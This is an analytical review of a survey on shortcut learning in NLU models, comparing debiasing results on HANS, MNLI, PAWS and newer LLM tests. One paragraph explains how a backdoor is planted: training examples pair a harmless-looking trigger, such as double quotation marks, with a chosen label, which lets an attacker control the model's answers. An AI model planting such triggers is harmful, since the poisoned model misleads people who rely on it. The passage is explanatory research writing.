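Du and colleagues are disappointed with the results. They report that debiased versions of BERT-base stay below 70% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Citing *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021), they add that RoBERTa-base can do better with standard training. The table lists these results alongside those from *UNMASK*, in which Ravuru and Srivastava tested debiasing after identifying the cues each model used.

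| Study | BERT-base, standard training | BERT-base, debiased | RoBERTa-base, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 62.4% | 69.2% (reweighting) | – |
| Utama and colleagues, *Mind the Trade-off* | 61.1% | 69.1% (confidence regularization) | – |
| Utama and colleagues, *Unknown Biases* | 61.5% | 69.7% (reweighting, shallow model) | – |
| Bhargava and colleagues | 54.0% or 69% | 50.6% (HEX) | 73.1% or 77.7% |
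| Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4% | 65.0% (product of experts, variant) | 74.5% |

The numbers support both claims, but the paper by Bhargava and colleagues is weak evidence for the second one. They tested only one explicit debiasing method, HEX, which tries to remove superficial information from the model's final output. HEX performed at chance on HANS and reached only 56% on MNLI, so outperforming it shows little. *UNMASK* offers a fairer comparison because it tests stronger methods in one setup. Plain product of experts raised BERT from 52.4% to 63.8%, and a variant that also balances the cues across labels reached 65.0%. Both scores are well below the 74.5% that RoBERTa reached with standard training. Debiasing still helped RoBERTa, which reached 78.0% with product of experts.

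The review doesn't mention that Bhargava and colleagues also trained BERT-base in the standard way with two different programs and got average HANS scores of 54.0% and 69%, with almost the same accuracy on MNLI. They suspect that batch size affected the variation between runs, and they found that longer fine-tuning helps. The 69% score is about as high as the best score for a debiased BERT-base in the table. A gain of seven or eight points may therefore be no larger than the effect of training details unrelated to debiasing. Studies that compare both methods in the same code, as Ravuru and Srivastava do, avoid most of this problem. Even there, scores for debiased BERT varied by about four points between runs, so the difference between 63.8% and 65.0% means little.

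Average HANS scores can hide large changes in behaviour. BERT already does well on the half with true entailments, so any benefit from debiasing has to appear in the other half. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, report scores for that half separately. On false entailments with full word overlap, BERT scored 38.9% with standard training and between 53% and 75% with eight debiasing setups. When the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise, its score rose from 6.5% to between 13% and 58%. Debiasing changed BERT's behaviour, but by very different amounts for these two closely related shortcuts.

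### What changes inside the model

Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether models that score better on HANS have stopped representing the shortcut. They used probes, simple linear classifiers that receive only the vector BERT computes for a sentence pair. One probe predicted whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Its compression score is the number of bits needed to encode the right answers without the vectors, divided by the number needed with them, so a score of 1 means the vectors don't help.

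BERT's score was 1.9 before fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning on MNLI raised it to 3.2, and the eight debiasing setups raised it further, to between 3.6 and 4.9. Increasing γ in debiased focal loss also made the cue easier to extract. Exceptions included two models trained on SNLI that improved on HANS without a higher score. A later paper, *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), found the same general pattern for earlier methods on MNLI, but its own method, DCT, didn't increase the extractability of several biases at once.

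A model doesn't necessarily misuse a cue that is easy to extract. To learn that high overlap can be misleading, for example, it may have to represent overlap well. *UNMASK* offers some support for this. Ravuru and Srivastava used a method called LEACE to erase the directions in BERT's vectors that carry the verified cues. This lowered BERT's MNLI score by about 15 points and was ineffective at debiasing it.

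Du and colleagues interpret the probing results differently. If debiasing leaves the cue in the encoder, the improvement may come from the classification head, the small final layer that turns vectors into labels. They suggest updating only the head, which would take much less computation than retraining the whole model.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested a method of this kind, deep feature reweighting. They froze the encoder and retrained the head on data in which each label was equally common with and without each cue. This didn't work on NLI. BERT lost 3.4 points on MNLI with no compensating gain in robustness, and RoBERTa performed about as it had with standard training. When they instead fine-tuned all of BERT on balanced groups, it kept its MNLI accuracy and its HANS score was competitive with the other methods. This suggests that the encoder has to change too, at least for overlap and syntax.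 Ravuru and Srivastava argue that a head retrained on a frozen encoder can't reweight syntactic patterns spread across three labels.

The result was the opposite on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation can become shortcuts to the label "toxic". The measure is accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities. Retraining the head raised this from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, the best results of any method tested. Product of experts reached about 66% and 65%. Retraining the head plausibly works here because the encoder already represents insults and identity terms separately, so a new head only has to weigh them differently. The review's suggestion is therefore sound for some tasks, but not for the one it discusses most.

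### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Du and colleagues leave open whether a model must lose in-distribution accuracy to become more robust. Across pre-trained models, accuracy and robustness tend to rise together. For example, RoBERTa-base beats BERT-base on both MNLI and HANS. But debiasing a single model usually lowers its in-distribution accuracy somewhat. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.5% with reweighting and to 83.0% with product of experts.

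Some loss of accuracy is expected, because a shortcut helps on data where it predicts the label. But these methods also reduce the effective amount of training data. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues found that product of experts lost accuracy largely on the examples that the bias-only model could solve. Those examples can contain useful information about language as well as a shortcut, but the main model learns little from them. Confidence regularization keeps them in training, which may be why it didn't reduce accuracy on MNLI.

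It did reduce accuracy on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Word overlap alone is enough to solve almost 80% of the training examples. The bias-only model was right with confidence above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% for MNLI. Most of the flattened targets are therefore close to uniform, which may give the new model too little to learn from.

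The same study shows that debiasing can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. PAWS is a test set of question pairs with high word overlap, most of which are not duplicates. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the non-duplicates from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on the duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%. Confidence regularization changed both accuracies less, to 19.8% and 91.0%. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to make the training data more varied helped. Overall accuracy on the remaining pairs was then 77.1% with confidence regularization and 71.6% with standard training.

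In their work on unknown shortcuts, Utama and colleagues recovered some in-distribution accuracy by gradually restoring the weight of the down-weighted examples during training. But when they restored the examples to full weight by the end, robustness fell back to the level of standard training, because the model could still learn the shortcut late in training.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, avoid retraining. For a known shortcut, a second language model rewrites the input once for each value the shortcut can take, and the method averages the original model's predictions over the rewrites. If the task is to infer a person's occupation from a biography and gender is the shortcut, the rewrites differ in names and pronouns. In tests with six LLMs on two text-classification benchmarks, the method often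 performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut was balanced across labels. It assumes that the second model can change the shortcut without changing anything relevant to the label. This is realistic for pronouns but much harder for word overlap, because reducing the overlap means rewording the sentences whose relation the original model has to judge.

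## Whether the argument holds for larger models, and how the article was received

The broader argument of Du and colleagues is that models learn cues peculiar to a dataset, that these cues fail on other data, and that benchmark scores therefore overstate how much the models understand. It ends with the "key takeaway" that training on data isn't enough without domain knowledge.

The first three steps are well supported for fine-tuned models of BERT's size. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because we can infer little about a much larger model trained on more varied text from a model that fails after fine-tuning on one skewed dataset.

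### What shortcuts cost

The review's figure of a 20% loss comes from Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks and tested it on both ordinary data and test sets where common shortcuts fail.

| Task | Ordinary test | Tests where shortcuts fail |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2% | 59.8% (HANS) |
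| FEVER (checking claims against evidence) | 86.2% | 58.9% and 64.5% (two "symmetric" sets) |
| Quora Question Pairs | 90.9% | 48.9% and 34.7% (two PAWS sets) |

The losses range from 22 to 56 points. They are close to worst cases, because researchers designed these test sets to make shortcuts fail. A more ordinary change of data can also lower scores considerably. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) reports that RoBERTa, after training on six reading-comprehension datasets, had an average F1 score 19.5 points lower on six other datasets, although that drop may have causes besides shortcuts.

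The review addresses whether people can trust such models mostly implicitly, by linking shortcut learning to discrimination and to deliberately planted triggers. If past mortgage rejections correlate with postcodes or surnames, for example, a model can use these as cues and treat some groups of applicants worse.

The review gives no numbers for this, but Si and colleagues ran a relevant experiment. They gave GPT-3 eight worked examples and then asked it questions about people from different social groups. Some questions were ambiguous, so the correct answer was that nobody could tell. GPT-3 got 96.8% of these right with a balanced set of examples, but 2.6% when every example was an ambiguous question with a stereotyped answer. Its bias score, which is 0 for no bias and 100 for always following the stereotype, rose from 2.4 to 24.7.

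Examples that contradicted the stereotypes had almost the same effect, with 2.5% accuracy and a bias score of 23.6. GPT-3 seems to have learned from both sets of examples to always pick a person, and then relied on stereotypes from pre-training. Adding an instruction to treat groups equally and admit uncertainty raised accuracy on ambiguous questions to 96.6%, but cut accuracy on questions with a clear answer from 97.3% to 51.5%.

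A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a shortcut that an attacker creates on purpose by adding training examples in which a harmless-looking pattern, such as double quotation marks, always appears with a chosen label. The model learns the link, and the attacker can later use the pattern to control its answer. An ordinary test won't reveal the backdoor if the test data doesn't contain the pattern. Companies can use the same technique to watermark a model, since its response to a secret trigger helps prove who owns it.

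### Size and pre-training below a billion parameters

Du and colleagues argue that smaller models depend more on shortcuts because they have less capacity. They cite comparisons in which the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa generalized better than the base versions. They also cite a 2021 theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, which gives a minimum size for a model that fits noisy data and still resists small changes to its input. The theorem is weaker support because it isn't about shortcuts and doesn't imply that every model above that size is robust.

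The compression experiments are more relevant. DistilBERT is a 66-million-parameter model trained to imitate BERT. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues found that it scored only 1.9 points below BERT-base on MNLI but 8.6 points below it on HANS, where its score of 51.2% was close to guessing. Removing 60% of BERT's weights lowered its score by 0.8 points on MNLI and 7.0 on HANS.

They also used Gururangan and colleagues' split of MNLI into easy examples, which can be answered from the hypothesis alone, and harder ones. The accuracy gap between the two groups was 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed and 22.7 points with 85% removed. They think compression itself causes some of the loss. But a model of DistilBERT's size that they pre-trained without having it imitate a larger model reached only 52.2% on HANS, so most of the loss seems to come from the smaller size.

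The review's other factor is the pre-training objective. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, while ELECTRA learns to spot words that another network has replaced. ELECTRA and RoBERTa both beat BERT on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. The objective may explain part of this, but RoBERTa also trained on much more text than BERT. Its advantage could therefore be evidence that more training data helps, which would count against the review's conclusion.

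### GPT-3 and prompting

For larger models, the review relies on comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 sixteen worked examples from MNLI or Quora Question Pairs and compared it with fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa.

| Test | BERT (340M) | RoBERTa (354M) | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| HANS | 71.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| Quora Question Pairs | 91.3% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
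| PAWS | 40.1% | 39.5% | 73.7% |

GPT-3 has a large advantage on PAWS, but it scored below RoBERTa on HANS. The gap between its MNLI and HANS scores is small mainly because its MNLI score is low. Du and colleagues describe GPT-3 as slightly worse on the ordinary tests, but on MNLI it trailed by about 9 to 12 points. They do point out that it still had trouble with parts of HANS. On the rule about complete grammatical units, it got 87.2% of the entailments right but only 42.2% of the non-entailments.

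This comparison changes the method as well as the size, since GPT-3 wasn't fine-tuned on these datasets. The review reports a result that suggests the method matters. Utama and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large resisted the word-overlap shortcut when they prompted it without training, but lost this resistance as they fine-tuned it on more labelled examples.

Size alone is not enough either. Another GPT-3 variant, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 42.4% on PAWS, close to BERT's score. The variant in the table scored 80.5% on PAWS with four examples, higher than with 16.

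In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models benefit from the meaning of an instruction. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates for NLI. Some asked the right question, such as whether the premise justifies the hypothesis. Others asked a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news, and others included an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

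When the models also received a few labelled examples, they learned as fast with irrelevant instructions as with correct ones. GPT-3, tested with 16 examples, did no better with correct instructions than with misleading ones. The main exception was T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many written prompts. Without examples, it did better on average with correct instructions than with the other kinds. Yet it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the sentence was grammatical, the same score as with one of the correct instructions.

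Du and colleagues infer that prompts don't help models in the way that instructions help people. That is a fair reading, but the result provides little evidence about shortcuts in the data. A model may learn the task from the labelled examples and make little use of the template. Webson and Pavlick also report that their models did reasonably well on HANS, and think it unlikely that the models relied only on heuristics.

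### Do larger models use more shortcuts?

Later tests seemed to contradict the review's claim about model size. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models, and later two more from the Llama 3 family, on six kinds of shortcut. They used parts of HANS, along with MNLI examples that they altered by adding negations or repetitive filler, or by rewriting premises in biblical English. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% on ordinary MNLI examples to 54.3% when the hypothesis ended with a true but irrelevant statement such as "and green is not red". Such sentences are odd, so some of the errors may have causes other than shortcut learning.

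The next table shows accuracy on the false entailments for the grammatical-unit rule, where guessing gives 50%. Chain-of-thought prompts include an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after three MNLI examples | Chain of thought, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.4% | 33.1% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.8% | 12.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 34.9% | 1.6% | 25.3% |
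| Llama 3 8B | 40.1% | – | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.1% | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless they reason step by step. The table supports this only in part. Llama 3 fits the pattern, but when Llama 2 answers directly without examples, it first gets worse and then improves as it gets larger. GPT-4 did best overall. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped, as the review suggested it might, but Llama 2 70B did worse with it than when answering directly without examples.

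A low score here may also reflect a general preference for one answer, largely regardless of the sentences, and not only a shortcut. Llama 2 13B got 95.9% of the entailment examples right but only 0.8% of the non-entailment examples, so it answered "entailment" almost every time. It also favoured that answer on ordinary MNLI examples.

All of these models are now several generations old. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, drew the same conclusion about size from a wider set of studies of prompted models. One explanation they mention is that larger models are better at learning patterns, including misleading ones, from the examples in a prompt. This doesn't directly contradict the review's evidence, because that evidence comes mostly from fine-tuned models with under a billion parameters.

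### Tests without nouns

The most useful recent test is from November 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from test items, which often leaves a human reader unable to work out the answer. They tested eight LLMs and fine-tuned RoBERTa models on MNLI and ANLI, and calculated how much of its above-chance performance each model kept:

*R* = 100 × (*s*_perturbed − *c*) / (*s*_clean − *c*)

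Here *s* is the score with or without the change and *c* is the score expected from guessing. If accuracy on a three-label task falls from 83% to 58%, *R* is about 50.

Where possible, they also corrected for a model's tendency to favor one answer, which complicates the Llama results. They subtracted each answer's average score across all items from its score on each item, then chose the highest-scoring answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, and the correction raised its *R* from 22 to 49.

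The models that answered directly all kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI. RoBERTa had the highest MNLI figure, and the highest for an LLM was 70%. Size made little difference. OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B, which were trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI, and 14% and 19% on ANLI. Comparing these two models isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies, but they are only one pair.

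The models might have done well on MNLI because they had seen it in pre-training. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other LLMs wrote the hypotheses, and the researchers kept only items where volunteers agreed with the intended label. Of the 368 items, 168 imitated MNLI's style, 148 avoided its best-known cues, and 52 were pairs of sentences from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles.

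Without nouns, all eight LLMs kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way instead kept less on the MNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the cue-free ones (62–74%). Memorization can't explain these results, because no model had seen the items. They are good evidence that current LLMs can exploit the kind of cue the review describes. But the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses, and most items had only one human label.

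Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, so it showed little of the usual contrast. That result comes from 400 items per task and isn't corrected for answer preference. On the new items, Grok also did better without nouns when the MNLI cues were present. Reasoning may reduce the dependence on cues, but one model isn't enough to establish this, especially since the researchers couldn't run it with reasoning switched off.

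These experiments measure what a model does with much of the text removed. A model may rely on cues then, but still use the full meaning when it has the whole sentence.

### Is training on data alone enough?

Du and colleagues say that purely data-driven models perform low-level pattern recognition. They think this may be enough for finding names in a text, but that harder language understanding is "nearly impossible" for such models. That claim hasn't held up, since all eight LLMs in the 2026 study scored between 93% and 98% on the complete cue-free items. The two OLMo 3 models scored 94.6% and 98.0%, even though they were base versions, with neither the later training that turns a model into an assistant nor any fine-tuning on NLI.

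These items are fairly easy, but the results on ANLI support the same conclusion. A RoBERTa-large model trained on ANLI and three other datasets averaged 56.1% on ANLI. Without any task-specific fine-tuning, OLMo 3 32B reached 61.6%, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2% and Grok 4.7 77.9%. These scores leave room for improvement, but they are far higher than "nearly impossible" would suggest.

Defending the review by counting instructions and human feedback as domain knowledge would not explain the base models. It would also make the thesis hard to test, since the review already uses the term broadly. One example is TableFormer, a model with information about table structure built into its architecture. But the review also recommends better pre-training objectives, more common-sense knowledge in fine-tuning and harder test sets. A developer could do most of this and still rely on learning from data.

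The narrower claim, that models use shortcuts, is much better supported. A model can understand a sentence pair well enough to answer correctly and still use a cue when one is available. High scores on cue-free items count against the claim that such models can't understand difficult language, but they don't show that the models have stopped using shortcuts.

### How later work uses the article

Most of the later papers discussed here use the review as a summary of the problem. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, cite it once, for the point that shortcut rules fail on out-of-distribution data. They rely much more on the 2021 experimental study that Mengnan Du led, which they credit with finding that BERT loses over 20%. Yuan and colleagues mention the review in one sentence, as an overview of work on robustness.

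Other researchers have made more use of the review's classifications. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), Tang, Kong and colleagues put artificial cues into prompts and found that models use these cues even though the models' parameters don't change. They divide what a model can learn from such a prompt into robust and non-robust knowledge, citing Andrew Ilyas and colleagues for the distinction, along with a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues that is apparently the first version of the review.

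Song and colleagues extend an earlier list of shortcuts, apparently the review's. They keep lexical, overlap, position and style shortcuts, and add others that matter for prompting. Their main division is between "acquired" shortcuts, which a model picks up from examples in the prompt, and "instinctive" ones, which come from training, such as a preference for common words as answers.

Many of the review's remedies are less useful for large models. Methods such as product of experts change a model during fine-tuning, which is expensive for an LLM and can make it lose other things it has learned. Researchers more often change the prompt or adjust the output probabilities. For example, they replace the input with "N/A", see which answer the model favors, and correct its later answers for that bias.

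Talman and Chatzikyriakidis studied the same problem in 2026 without citing the review. They went back to the original experiments on hypothesis cues, word overlap and word order, several of which the review had summarized.
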